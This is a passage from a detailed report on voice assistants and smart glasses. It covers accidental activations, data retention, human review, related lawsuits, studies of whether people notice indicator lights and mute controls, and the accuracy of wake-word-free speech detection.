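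Amazon moved the people who had used the option to a similarly named setting, "don't save recordings". The old setting kept the audio of a misfire on the device, but under the new one Amazon receives the audio and deletes it after processing. Owners can still choose how long Amazon stores recordings, but they can keep a misfire from reaching Amazon only by preventing it or turning off the microphone.

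The settings that remain can be slow to work and hard to find. De Clark and colleagues found that turning off Alexa's voice history could take up to 36 hours to take effect. They also timed three young adults looking for the setting. They averaged 95 seconds for Google Home, 103 for Alexa and 140 for Siri on a laptop, where the control is under "Analytics & Improvements" rather than with the other Siri settings. A test with three people can reveal that a menu is confusing, but it is too small to establish which company's menu is easiest to use.

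### What remains after deletion

Deleting a recording doesn't undo what the assistant did with it. Suppose Alexa mistakes a line of television dialogue for a request and sets a reminder. If the owner deletes the recording and its transcript, Amazon can keep the reminder, because it stores a record of Alexa's actions separately. It can also keep a copy of the transcript if the owner reported the mistake to Amazon, and copies of data that no longer identify the owner. Deletion also doesn't remove any transcript an outside app's developer has received.

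Deleting a recording also leaves any model trained on it unchanged. During training, each example slightly changes many of the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and thousands of other examples change the same numbers. To remove one recording's influence completely, a company would normally have to retrain the model without it. Amazon states that it may keep and use systems trained on a customer's data after deleting the data.

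A wake-word detector trained on a misfire learns to give certain sounds a higher or lower score, but it doesn't store a recording that an engineer could play back. If a misfire helps it reject "a letter", the detector is unlikely to reveal who said the phrase. The risk is greater if a company trains a large language model on transcripts, because these models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Google trains generative AI models on the Gemini for Home activity of users who leave their history on.

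A company may also draw conclusions about the user from a request. To test this, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Privacy*, created new accounts and asked each assistant questions that suited an invented person, such as a renter or someone interested in beauty products. They then used the companies' data-disclosure tools to see which labels the accounts had acquired. Over 20 months they ran 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries.

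Alexa accounts used for shopping commands were always labeled with the matching interest, after an average of about eight days, while accounts used for general questions got no interest labels. Google labeled 80 percent of accounts as renters after 60 Google Assistant questions suggesting that the user rented a home, but questions suggesting that the user had children never produced the right label. Google had also labeled 195 of 200 new accounts as homeowners before anyone used them, so a label doesn't prove that Google learned something from speech. The researchers found no labels from Siri requests.

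These were all deliberate requests, repeated many times on the same theme. A single misfire would probably have much less effect, unless Alexa interpreted it as a shopping command. Opting out also worked. When the researchers turned off ad personalization on Google accounts and turned it back on a week later, the old labels did not return in the next four weeks. Google now says it doesn't use Gemini for Home interactions to show ads, but the text of requests to the older Assistant can still influence ads.

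### The people who listen

In summer 2019, news reports revealed that people working for the makers of voice assistants were listening to users' recordings to transcribe and label them. Many users had assumed that only software processed their requests. The Verge's *Amazon will let you opt out of human review of Alexa recordings* reported that Google and Apple had paused the work, while Amazon continued it and offered a clearer way to opt out. It attributed all three decisions to pressure from the European Union.

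All four companies in the first table now use human reviewers, under different rules. Apple lets only its own employees hear audio, and only from users who opt in, but other reviewers can see transcripts. Under Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, a reviewer may also see details related to a request, such as the names of the user's contacts. Google requires separate consent before reviewers can hear audio, but they may read transcripts without it. Amazon's reviewers examine what it calls "an extremely small sample" of interactions, and users can exclude their recordings. Meta changes the pitch of voices before its reviewers hear them, which can disguise the speaker but doesn't remove names or addresses from the conversation.

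The person recorded may not be the one who chose to share audio with Apple. According to Apple's *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off*, a HomePod takes its setting from the iPhone that set it up. A woman who opts in while setting up her phone, expecting to share her own requests, also opts in the HomePod in her kitchen. If it misfires during dinner and sends audio to Apple, a reviewer could hear her guests.

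Companies have a good reason to review misfires, because a person can usually tell that nobody was calling the assistant when the software could not. Apple trained its improved second check partly on recordings of false triggers, and Google uses transcripts of accidental activations to make them rarer for all users. Deleting these recordings and transcripts immediately would make future misfires harder to prevent.

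But the people in those recordings had not chosen to speak to an assistant or to help train it. A company could avoid much of this conflict by collecting misfires from paid volunteers, or by asking users after a misfire whether it may keep the recording. Both methods would produce fewer examples, and people might refuse permission most often for the private conversations that the detector handles badly.

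Misfires may also make up a larger share of what reviewers hear than the phrase "small sample" suggests. In the Alexa histories that Le and colleagues studied, 19 percent of the records were apparently unintended, so a random sample of those records would contain about the same share of misfires. Meta considers reviewers especially helpful with speech that machines are likely to misinterpret. If it selects recordings for that reason, the share could be higher. None of the four companies' privacy pages gives the share of reviewed recordings that are misfires.

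A misfire can do more harm if the device records video and people review it. In March 2026, contractors in Nairobi said they had been paid to study hours of raw footage from Meta's glasses, according to TechSpot's article on the glasses' later recording fault. The footage came from a feature called "live AI", and the contractors labeled it to help train Meta's computer-vision systems. Some of it showed people using the bathroom, getting dressed or having sex.

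The contractors' account describes what reviewers saw but doesn't establish that the glasses had activated by mistake. A wearer might have started the feature on purpose and forgotten about it, or never considered that a person would watch the footage. The footage could still include someone who had not agreed to be recorded or watched. If the wearer started the feature on purpose, a lower rate of false accepts would not help that person.

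### Lawsuits and official guidance

In January 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle *Lopez v. Apple*, the best-known lawsuit over unintended activations. American Siri users had begun the class action in 2019, alleging that Siri recorded conversations when nobody had said "Hey Siri" and that some of these reached advertisers, who used them to target ads (Fortune, 2025). Apple admitted no wrongdoing. The judge approved the settlement's terms as fair in autumn 2025 but did not rule on whether the accusations were true.

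The class covered people in the United States and its territories whose private communications Apple had obtained through an unintended activation between 17 September 2014 and 31 December 2024. Each could claim up to $20 a device for up to five devices that had activated by accident during a private conversation, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*. Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to publish an explanation of its opt-in for saving audio. ClaimDepot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement* noted that an appeal delayed the payments, which were due to begin around 23 January 2026.

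The evidence is much stronger for the allegation about unintended activation than for the one about advertising. Both large 2020 audits recorded a HomePod activating without its wake phrase. On advertising, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found no sign that Apple built profiles from Siri requests. But their Siri tests began in 2023, four years after the lawsuit, and they could see only the labels Apple disclosed.

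The US government's 2023 case against Amazon was about how long the company kept recordings, not about misfires. The Federal Trade Commission, the country's consumer protection agency, alleged that Amazon had kept children's Alexa recordings too long and failed to honor parents' requests to delete data. Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty, according to *Everything you say to your Echo will be sent to Amazon*, but denied breaking the law. It publicly confirmed that it kept children's recordings indefinitely unless parents deleted them, and said this let parents see how their children used Alexa.

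Google has also settled a class action over unintended activations of Google Assistant. Some rulings in the private class action against Amazon favored the company, and none found that it had recorded people illegally. The Siri settlement avoided the counting problem that had held up the wiretapping claims against Amazon, because it let people state for themselves which of their devices had misfired.

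Dubois and colleagues thought it unclear whether a device that records without the user's authorization complies with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which requires companies to build data protection into the design of their products. Under the EDPB's 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, a company that discovers it has processed personal data by accident should check that it has a legal basis for each use of the data, and delete the data if it has none. The guidelines interpret the law and make no finding against any company. Following them, a company that kept recognized misfires for up to 90 days, as Meta does in the United States, would need a legal basis for doing so.

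## How well lights, sounds and mute controls inform people

A smart speaker lights up when it activates, a phone shows a colored dot when an app uses the microphone, and camera glasses have a small recording light. An indicator like this protects people only if it comes on every time the device captures something and people notice it, understand it and can act on it. On most of the smart speakers that researchers have examined, the light appears to be accurate, but there is much less evidence that people notice it.

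### Checking the light against logs and network traffic

Dubois and colleagues looked for three signs of each misactivation. A camera recorded the speaker's light, which shows that the speaker is listening for a request. A burst of outgoing data suggests that the speaker is sending audio, and an entry in the owner's Amazon or Google history shows that the company has stored a recording. If the light is reliable, it should be on whenever either of the other signs appears.

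The light and the history nearly always agreed. Depending on the device, between 96.4 and 99.3 percent of misactivations appeared in both. But the manufacturer controls both, so a recording that a company hid, or didn't know about, could be missing from both. Outgoing data is more independent evidence because it has to pass through the home's router. The speakers encrypt it, though, so an outsider can see how much data leaves the house but not whether it contains speech.

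The researchers therefore relied on the amount of data. They recorded each speaker's traffic for a week with nothing playing, then asked it a short question, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", at least 135 times. They counted only data going to the servers that the speaker contacted every time it activated. From the idle week they took the largest one-second peak, Bmax. From the questions they took the smallest peak that any activation produced, Amin. They set the threshold halfway between the two:

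X = (Bmax + Amin) / 2

Traffic above X counted as an activation. The table gives the peaks and thresholds in kilobytes per second, and the share of misactivations that both the camera and the traffic method detected.

| Speaker | Largest idle peak | Smallest activation peak | Threshold | Detected by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Home Mini | 41.7 | 50.5 | 46.1 | 100% |
| Echo Dot, 3rd generation | 8.9 | 15.5 | 12.2 | 97.6% |
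| Echo Dot, 2nd generation | 8.9 | 15.5 | 12.2 | 94.6% |
| Invoke | 9.7 | 17.4 | 13.6 | 81.0% |
| HomePod | 145.9 | 6.9 | 76.4 | Almost none |

The method works when every activation produces a higher peak than anything in the idle week, as on the Echo Dots. On the HomePod, the largest idle peak was about 21 times the smallest activation peak. With a threshold of 76.4, the method misses activations that produce little traffic and classifies some of the HomePod's routine traffic as speech. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because one low enough to catch every activation would also catch a great deal of idle traffic. The mismatch between the HomePod's light and its traffic therefore reflects a failure of the method and is no evidence that the light was wrong.

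The Invoke's 81 percent is harder to explain, since its idle and activation peaks didn't overlap. Perhaps its false activations sent less data than the questions used to set the threshold. In the audit by Schönherr and colleagues, Microsoft's server rejected nearly all of Cortana's false activations, so many of the uploads would have been short. Dubois and colleagues could not determine the cause without access to the decrypted traffic or the speaker's software.

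The camera recorded four misactivations that were missing from the companies' logs, and in three of them the network traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. The company may have received the sound without storing it, or stored it without listing it. Either way, an owner who checked the history later would not have known about the activation. In one other case, the log listed an activation but the camera recorded no light, and the researchers found no explanation when they watched the video again. They considered such events too rare to make secret recording a significant risk.

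The strongest evidence that the light reliably shows when a speaker is uploading audio comes from the one Echo whose traffic Schönherr and colleagues decrypted. For the other speakers, they also had to rely on traffic patterns. Their similar conclusion for the HomePod is less certain because its traffic has large peaks even when idle. The exception was the Xiaomi speaker, which appeared to upload audio with its light off when its detector had narrowly rejected a sound as the wake word, apparently so that the server could reverse that decision.

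People have also found ways to disable recording lights, and Meta now blocks the camera on its Ray-Ban glasses if someone tampers with the light, as Keverenge reported.

### Noticing a light

The best experiment on whether people notice an accurate light used laptops. For *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues invited 98 people to a laboratory, supposedly to study how people perform computer tasks. Each participant spent 10 to 15 minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk. At a random moment, the laptop's webcam recorded for ten seconds and a blue light came on beside the lens. This happened again while the participant filled in a paper test at the same desk.

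Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened, and then gave participants a list of possible events to choose from.

| | At the computer | Working on paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioned the light or the webcam unprompted | 27.6% | 0% |
| Chose the light from the list | 44.9% | 5.1% |
| Looked at the webcam in the recording | 48.9% | 4.3% |

(The last row covers the 94 people who allowed the researchers to use their recordings.)

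The recordings support the higher figures, even though a list can prompt people to claim they saw something they didn't. At the computer, everyone who looked at the webcam did so within four seconds, and most looked immediately. People who missed the light coming on didn't notice it later in the ten-second recording.

The paper task more closely resembles an unintended activation at home, where people may be cooking or talking with their backs to the speaker. But the 5 percent figure doesn't apply directly to a smart speaker, because an Echo's light ring is much larger than a webcam light but may also be across the room.

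A more conspicuous signal worked much better. In a second experiment with 81 people, 44 saw a translucent red camera symbol that filled the screen, blinked three times and then shrank into a corner, where it kept blinking. On the computer task, 93 percent of this group chose the symbol from the list, while 41 percent of the other group chose the ordinary light. On the paper task, the figures were 59 and 5 percent. The symbol differed from the light in size, color and movement, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. In a pilot test, making the ordinary light blink slowly didn't significantly improve results.

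Phones have a similar problem. Since version 12, Android has shown a colored dot at the top of the screen when an app is using the camera or microphone. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators*, Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues (2023) asked 122 Android users to complete tasks in simulated versions of four popular apps, with the dot either visible or hidden. In some tasks, the app had an obvious reason to use the camera or microphone, such as making a call. In others it didn't, such as when the simulated Spotify used the microphone while people looked for a song.

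The dot made no statistically significant difference to whether people knew that the app had used the camera or microphone. Guerra and colleagues point to inattentional blindness, the tendency to miss an unexpected sight while concentrating on something else. In a further test with 38 people, a larger and more explicit indicator did significantly better than the standard dot. Participants used the simulations in their phones' web browsers, where a dot in an imitation status bar might attract less attention than a real one.

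Sound can reach people who are looking elsewhere, but they may not notice it. In *Aware* (2016), a test of phone users who were mostly students, only 18 percent noticed an audible camera shutter sound. Portnoff and colleagues add that sound fails for people who are hard of hearing, who mute their computers or who leave their headphones plugged in.

### Knowing what a light means

The red symbol in the laptop experiment was easier to notice than the ordinary light but no easier to understand. Among participants at the computer, 25 percent of those who saw the symbol reported that the webcam had recorded them, compared with 38 percent of those with the ordinary light, though the difference could be due to chance. Several people remembered only red arrows or shapes. Some participants may have understood more than they reported if they didn't realize they could choose several events from the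 list.

People can also notice a warning and dismiss it. In a separate online survey of 492 webcam owners, Portnoff and colleagues found 19 whose webcam light had come on when they weren't using the camera. Eighteen considered this normal or attributed it to human error. The other had a virus that turned on the webcam to frighten victims into paying.

Owners of smart speakers have more to learn, because the same lights have many meanings. According to Amazon's *Light Indicators for Alexa+ on Echo Dot Max and Echo Studio*, a pair of pulsing blue lights on those 2025 models means Alexa is listening, with wider pulses for louder speech. Green means a call, and a brief purple light means Do Not Disturb is on.

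On the older Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined, a blue light pointed towards the person speaking while Alexa listened, circled while it prepared an answer, and faded in and out while it spoke. The server signalled the Echo to stop sending sound only when the answer was ready, so the microphone could still be live while the light circled. An owner could therefore wrongly take the circling light to mean that Alexa had stopped listening.

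*Assessing Effectiveness and Interpretability of Light Behaviors in Smart Speakers* (Kunchay and Abdullah, 2021) surveyed 1,006 smart speaker users from seven countries and found that they correctly identified an average of 37 percent of the speakers' light patterns. The average includes patterns other than the listening light, which owners may recognize more often because they see it whenever they make a request. Still, people who can't tell the light for a message from the light for an active microphone may learn to ignore both.

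Some people find even a simple dot confusing. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) examined how adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities respond to security and privacy notifications. One participant associated an orange microphone dot with a status indicator like the one in Microsoft Teams. Another guessed that it meant wifi because it was near the wifi icon.

### Recording lights on glasses

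Bystanders need an indicator more than owners do, since they may not know that a pair of glasses contains a camera. ConsumerAffairs' *Most Americans worry about being secretly recorded by smart wearables* (2026) reported that 85 percent of more than 1,000 Americans surveyed supported requiring smart glasses to display a visible indicator while recording. However, there is little evidence on whether such a light would inform bystanders.

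*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) states that the small white light on Ray-Ban Stories, an earlier model of Meta's glasses, becomes imperceptible in bright surroundings and means nothing to people who don't know the product. It cites three works for this, including *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues), a diary study with 15 participants followed by interviews. The wearers may well be right that their lights are hard to see, but that study examined their perspective, so it can't show how often bystanders detect recording.

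Other studies asked bystanders directly, though mostly about their attitudes. For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014), Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno interviewed 31 people in cafés about their reactions to such glasses. Wang and colleagues surveyed 293 bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in China. In sensitive settings, 65 to 90 percent of the bystanders said they would take defensive action against recording, which they could do only if they knew about it.

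*Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* (2020) comes closer to measuring detection. Its participants watched a video from a passer-by's point of view and then said whether the camera was easy to notice. Of the 90 who saw a camera built into glasses, 14 (16 percent) agreed that it was, compared with 78 (87 percent) of the 90 who saw a GoPro, a small but conspicuous action camera. The glasses group was also more uncomfortable with the idea of a wearable camera recording them. The question was about the camera, not a recording light, but people who haven't noticed a camera have little reason to look for its light.

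A light is no use to someone who can't see it. *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022) surveyed sighted, low-vision and blind people about how often they could detect a camera in 12 situations. Most sighted people said they could at least sometimes detect phones and security cameras, but they found smart glasses harder. Most blind participants answered "never" in every situation. These are people's own estimates, which can't account for cameras they failed to notice.

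A brief search found no study that tested how many people notice the recording light on smart glasses. Until there is one, done at realistic distances and in daylight, the best guide is the laptop results, which came from people sitting directly in front of the light.

### Muting, disconnecting and unplugging

Half of the HomePod's misactivations lasted no more than about four seconds, so an owner who sees the light come on during a private conversation usually can't reach the mute button before the speaker stops listening. It is quicker to stop talking. Mute controls are more useful before a private conversation than during a misactivation, so people have to remember to use them.

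Owners can shut off a microphone in three ways.

| | What stops the listening | What could undo it | How an owner can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software mute | A program discards the microphone's signal | A fault, an update or an intruder who controls the device | No direct check |
| Electrical disconnection | A switch cuts the microphone's power or signal | Somebody moving the switch back | By opening the device |
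| Unplugging | The device loses power | A battery, or somebody plugging it back in | By looking at the cable |

Saying the wake word to a muted speaker doesn't reliably test the mute button, because the speaker would stay silent whether the microphone was disconnected or software was ignoring it. An indicator light can also leave it unclear whether the hardware is on. Portnoff and colleagues note that most webcam lights share a circuit with the camera, so both come on together, but that software controls others. A mute light is most trustworthy when the switch that disconnects the microphone also turns on the light.

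Owners can't usually tell which kind of mute they have, and some don't trust it. Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, gave 16 smart speaker users in Saudi Arabia diaries and other exercises to complete at home, then interviewed them. Several used the mute button, and one muted the speaker whenever it wasn't needed. Others unplugged it during sensitive conversations because they doubted that muting worked. "I didn't trust the mute button," one said. The study didn't test whether their suspicions were correct, and 16 interviews can't show how common such distrust is.

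Unplugging is easy to verify but inconvenient. An unplugged speaker can't play music or run a timer, and it needs time to restart. Dubois and colleagues waited 90 seconds after restoring power before each test to be sure their speakers were ready. One of the Saudi participants avoided repeatedly switching the speaker on and off by keeping it in a bedroom, away from shared spaces.

Muting is less disruptive, but participants in *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2018) still found the speaker's own mute button inconvenient to use, though they were comfortable with its design and position. A very small fraction didn't know it existed. The study also tested add-on devices that cut a speaker's power or keep it from picking up speech. One glowed red while it was protecting the user, and participants thought it had broken. Some participants would have preferred a trustworthy control inside the speaker,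 which would take up no extra space and cost nothing more.

A control that people must remember to use will also sometimes fail. *Smart Webcam Cover* (Do, Park and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 200 webcam users and found that 61.5 percent occasionally forgot to put a manual cover back after using the camera. The paper's alternative automatically covers the lens whenever the camera isn't in use. The equivalent for a speaker would be a microphone that stays off until someone turns it on, but then nobody could start the assistant by voice alone.

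Other designers have tried to make muting visible to the whole room. *Making Privacy Graspable* (Tiefenau, Gerlitz and colleagues, 2019) proposes the Privacy Hat, an object that the owner places on top of a speaker to mute it. Guests could see at a glance that the speaker is muted, if someone has told them what the hat does. The designers expected the hat to encourage people to mute their speakers more often, but this was a prediction rather than a test result.

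### The Apple Watch and the people nearby

All these controls belong to the owner. A guest can ask a host to unplug a speaker, but a stranger on a train can't mute someone else's watch and may not know that it is listening. Apple has announced two features for its newest watches, both due in beta in late 2026, that treat the people nearby very differently.

Live Rewind shows an Apple Watch wearer a written snippet of what somebody said in the last 15 seconds. When the wearer presses the crown twice to use it, the watch plays a chime, even in silent mode or with headphones connected, and shows a full-screen animation and a microphone symbol. Apple intends these signals to alert people nearby. Because the signals come after the words in the snippet were spoken, people can object but can no longer avoid saying them. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims unless the wearer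 saves it or asks Siri about it.

Siri Recap takes notes on conversations throughout the day and summarizes them. The wearer can turn it on and off manually or set a schedule, such as "only at work", and the watch notifies the wearer whenever the schedule starts or stops it. Apple describes no chime or animation for anyone else, so a colleague will learn about the feature only if the wearer mentions it. Apple advises wearers to consider the people around them where conversations might be private.

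Adding Live Rewind's chime to Siri Recap would not alert people who join a meeting after Recap starts. A light that stayed on or a sound that repeated could reach them, but it would also interrupt the conversation. Wang and colleagues asked 20 researchers and experienced users to assess 12 ways of protecting bystanders from camera glasses, and similarly found that the signals that kept bystanders informed also disrupted social interaction.

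## Assistants that respond without a wake word

When somebody says "Alexa", everyone in the room can hear that a request is coming. Some assistants accept requests without that signal. In a follow-up mode, a person who has said "Alexa, play some jazz" can then say "a bit louder" without repeating the name. Other assistants have no wake word, so any sentence might be a request.

A wake-word detector searches for one pattern of sounds and can ignore everything else. Without a wake word, the assistant has to judge whether each utterance is addressed to it, a task engineers call device-directed speech detection. The words alone may not be enough to tell, because someone who says "turn that on" could be talking to a device or to a person.

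Dropping the wake word also makes mistakes harder to count. In the 2020 audits, researchers could search captions for "Alexa" to decide whether an activation was legitimate. Without a wake word, someone has to listen to each utterance and judge whom the speaker was addressing.

*Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection*, a 2025 paper by Chi, Pesce and colleagues at Apple, gives an idea of how much harder the task is. It reports the equal error rate of a program with about five million parameters, small enough to run on a personal device. To find this rate, researchers adjust the program's threshold until the share of other speech it wrongly accepts equals the share of genuine requests it wrongly rejects. At an equal error rate of 5 percent, the program accepts 5 of every 100 utterances meant for somebody else and misses 5 of every 100 requests.

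| How the request starts | Equal error rate |
| --- | --- |
| "Hey Agent" | 1.05% |
| "Agent" | 4.19% |
| No wake word (follow-up) | 8.70% |

("Hey Agent" is presumably a stand-in for Apple's own wake phrase.)

Even a much larger model is less accurate at recognizing speech meant for the assistant than at detecting a wake phrase. In *SELMA*, Wagner, Churchill and colleagues (2025) trained one model of about eight billion parameters to detect the wake phrase, transcribe speech and judge whether it was meant for the assistant. The model did better than separate programs at both detection tasks, with equal error rates of 0.12 percent for the wake phrase and 7.78 percent for device-directed speech. The second rate is about 65 times the first, although the two tests used different recordings.

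### Sound, words and uncertainty

To judge whether speech is meant for it, a program can start with how the voice sounds. People tend to speak more loudly, slowly and deliberately to devices than to each other, and at a higher pitch, as Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026) note in *Selective Attention System (SAS)*. Background noise and overlapping voices can hide these differences.

The words of an utterance also provide evidence of whether it is meant for the assistant. A speech recognizer transcribes the utterance, and a language model estimates whether the transcript is a request. This method fails when the transcript is wrong or when the sentence could be addressed to either the assistant or another person.

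The recognizer's uncertainty can also help, as it does in Apple's checks after a wake word. In *A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models*, Wagner, Churchill and colleagues (2024) used four measures of it: how well the sounds fit the transcript, how plausible the word sequence was, how confident the recognizer was in each word, and how many alternatives it considered.

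To combine the evidence, they trained two small networks to convert the sound and the uncertainty measures into the numerical form that a language model uses for words. The language model, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, then used all the evidence to estimate the probability that the speaker was addressing the assistant. They trained the system on about 80,000 utterances, half of them requests, and tested it on about 14,000 requests and 23,000 other utterances. About 12 percent of the test requests began with a wake phrase.

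The table shows the equal error rates with two models for analyzing the sound. Whisper was trained to transcribe speech, and CLAP was trained to match sounds with written descriptions.

| Evidence | With Whisper | With CLAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty only | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Words only | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Sound only | 11.0% | 19.1% |
| Sound and words | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| All three | 8.0% | 7.5% |

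The paper's headline improvements, 39 percent over words alone and 61 percent over sound alone, both come from the CLAP column. The second figure is large partly because CLAP alone did poorly. The combined CLAP system's error rate was about 32 percent lower than Whisper's 11.0 percent for sound alone. Replacing GPT-2 with a version about twelve times larger lowered the best error rate to 6.5 percent.

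Uncertainty is weak evidence by itself but improves accuracy when combined with other signals. An earlier paper, *Multimodal Data and Resource Efficient Device-directed Speech Detection with Large Foundation Models* (Wagner, Churchill and colleagues, 2023), found the same pattern, with equal error rates of 35 to 37 percent for uncertainty alone and about 8 percent for the best combination. It also found that a sound model with six million parameters, built to catch unintended activations, did better than a version of Whisper with 769 million, so a device may not need a huge model to judge the sound.

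These rates depend heavily on the recordings. For *SELMA*, Wagner and colleagues retrained a system of the 2024 design and tested it on an updated set of utterances. Its equal error rate was 10 percent instead of 6.5 percent. A lower rate in one paper than in another therefore doesn't show that a program is better.

Using words also reduces privacy, because the program has to transcribe everything people say near it, including the conversations it later rejects. If a server does the transcription, all of those conversations leave the house.

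### The request that came before

"Turn it up a bit" could be meant for an assistant or for another person, but it is much less ambiguous just after "play music". In *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models*, Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues (2024) measured how much the earlier request helps. They recorded 1,300 people who worked on tasks such as crossword puzzles and asked an assistant for help. From the recordings they extracted about 245,000 pairs of utterances. The first utterance in each pair was a request to the assistant, but only about one in five of the second utterances were.

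The researchers gave a language model with seven billion parameters the text of both utterances. For the follow-up, they could also include the recognizer's eight best guesses, each with a score for how likely it was. A list might contain "turn it up a bit", "turn it up a bet" and "term it up a pit". They then trained the model to classify the follow-up and set the threshold so that it missed 10 percent of genuine follow-ups.

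| What the model received | Other speech wrongly accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Best guess at the follow-up | 11.4% |
| Eight guesses | 8.3% |
| Best guess and the earlier request | 6.1% |
| Eight guesses and the earlier request | 4.8% |

Adding the earlier request to the eight guesses cut false accepts by 42 percent. In a version that trained only a small set of added parameters, false accepts fell by 30 percent, from 8.7 to 6.1 percent. The paper summarizes the reductions as 20 to 40 percent. The researchers listened to some of the corrected mistakes and found that the follow-up had not continued the first request, which the model could detect only if its input included that request.

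Missing one follow-up in ten would annoy many users. At a lower threshold, the best system missed only 5 percent of follow-ups but accepted 16.7 percent of other speech, more than three times as much as before.

When the researchers only described the task to the language model instead of training it for the task, it accepted 46.7 percent of speech not meant for the assistant. Adding the earlier request raised this to 74.7 percent. Some newer general-purpose models do far better on easy cases. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested three models on 880 remarks from a virtual environment, each clearly addressed either to an AI agent or to another person. Two models classified more than 98 percent correctly, but the third answered 61.9 percent of the remarks meant for the other person, even when the speaker used that person's name.

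In follow-up modes, another request is fairly likely because somebody has just called the assistant. Sowański and Leszczyński (2026) keep this advantage in *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations* by requiring a wake word at the start and judging only whether the speech that follows is meant for the assistant. An assistant that never requires a wake word has to make the same judgment all day, when nearly all the speech around it is meant for somebody else.

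### Few utterances are for the assistant

An equal error rate is calculated from separate error rates for requests and other speech, so it doesn't reflect how common each is. In the 2024 test by Wagner and colleagues, 38 percent of the utterances were requests, but the share in a home is probably much smaller. As an illustration, Kim, Anjum and colleagues assume that a smart speaker picks up about 100 segments of speech an hour during the day, 8 of them meant for the device.

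The quantity that matters to the household is precision, the share of the assistant's responses that answer a genuine request. It depends on the share of speech that is for the device (b), the share of genuine requests the program accepts, called recall (r), and the share of other speech it wrongly accepts (f):

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose a program processes 100 segments an hour, 8 of which are requests. With a recall of 95 percent, it answers an average of 7.6 requests an hour. If it also accepts 5 percent of the other 92 segments, it makes an average of 4.6 false responses an hour.

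| Other speech accepted | Correct responses an hour | False responses an hour | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 62% |
| 1% | 7.6 | 0.9 | 89% |

A program that correctly identifies 95 percent of requests and 95 percent of other speech would therefore be wrong more than a third of the times it responded. The combined system, with an equal error rate of 7.5 percent, would have a precision of 88 percent on its own test recordings but only about 52 percent in this home. If a family made one request in every 100 segments, even the program that accepts 1 percent of other speech would be wrong about half the times it responded.

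These rates are high compared with those of wake-word assistants. Cortana misfired most in both 2020 audits. It had 0.40 misactivations an hour in one and 0.68 false accepts an hour in the other, where the server rejected all but 0.03 an hour. To match the rate of 0.40, an assistant in the example could accept only about one in 230 of the other segments, and to match 0.03, only about one in 3,000.

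The comparison favors assistants without a wake word because it assumes they hear much less speech. The audits played speech almost continuously, while 100 segments an hour come to only about six minutes of speech if each lasts about 3.7 seconds, the average for other speech in Apple's 2024 test. An evening of television would give an assistant far more than 92 chances to make a mistake.

### The Selective Attention System

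Kim, Anjum and colleagues, who work at a company called Attention Labs, built the Selective Attention System to make this decision on the device before any transcription. Separate software first detects that somebody is speaking. The system then works in three steps:

1. With two or more microphones, it works out where the main voice is coming from and suppresses sound from other directions, such as a television.
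2. A network with about 435,000 parameters uses the sound of the utterance to estimate the probability that it is for the device.
3. A smaller network looks at the previous eight seconds, including the earlier scores and the gaps between utterances, and produces a multiplier between 0 and 1.

The system multiplies the score by this number and passes the audio on only if the result is at least 0.70. For example, suppose an utterance scores 0.90. Just after a request, the multiplier could be 0.95, giving 0.86, so the system would accept the utterance. In the middle of a conversation between two people, the multiplier could be 0.40, giving 0.36, so the system would reject it. Rejected audio never leaves the device. The program takes up less than 20 megabytes and decides in under 150 milliseconds on an inexpensive processor.

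The company tested it on 60 hours of English recordings from homes and offices, with up to four people present. One person spoke to the device while the others held unscripted conversations. About 12 percent of the speech segments were addressed to the device. The recordings were designed to include many ambiguous remarks.

| | Sound only | With a camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 89% | 97% |
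| Recall | 83% | 93% |

With the camera, the system wrongly accepted 2.1 percent of other speech, and 7.8 percent when a television was on. Questions that television characters ask each other were a common cause. Raising the threshold to 0.82 reduced the error rate with the television on to 3.4 percent but lowered recall by six percentage points.

In the example home, a rate of 2.1 percent would produce 1.9 false responses an hour, as the paper reports, and 7.8 percent would produce about 7.2. At the lower rate, the system would make 7.4 correct responses an hour, so its precision would be about 79 percent rather than the published 97 percent. The test recordings contained a larger share of requests, but this explains only part of the difference, because the same error rates would give a precision of 86 percent on those recordings. The published precision is an average over recording sessions,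 which gives a short, easy session as much weight as a long, difficult one.

Many speakers and watches have no camera. Using only sound, the system accepted 3.8 percent of all speech addressed to other people. At that rate, the example home would get about 3.5 false responses an hour, and precision would be about 65 percent.

Kim, Anjum and colleagues credit much of the system's accuracy to the eight seconds of history. When they removed the third step, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.95 to 0.57, and recall fell from 93 percent to about 55 percent. The drop in recall doesn't fit the design they describe. A multiplier of 1 or less can only lower a score, so removing it should let through at least as many genuine requests. The follow-up study by Rudovic and colleagues is better evidence that context helps. The company did all the testing itself on private recordings,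 though it offers outsiders a five-hour sample to check the results.

### Gaze, raised wrists and other physical cues

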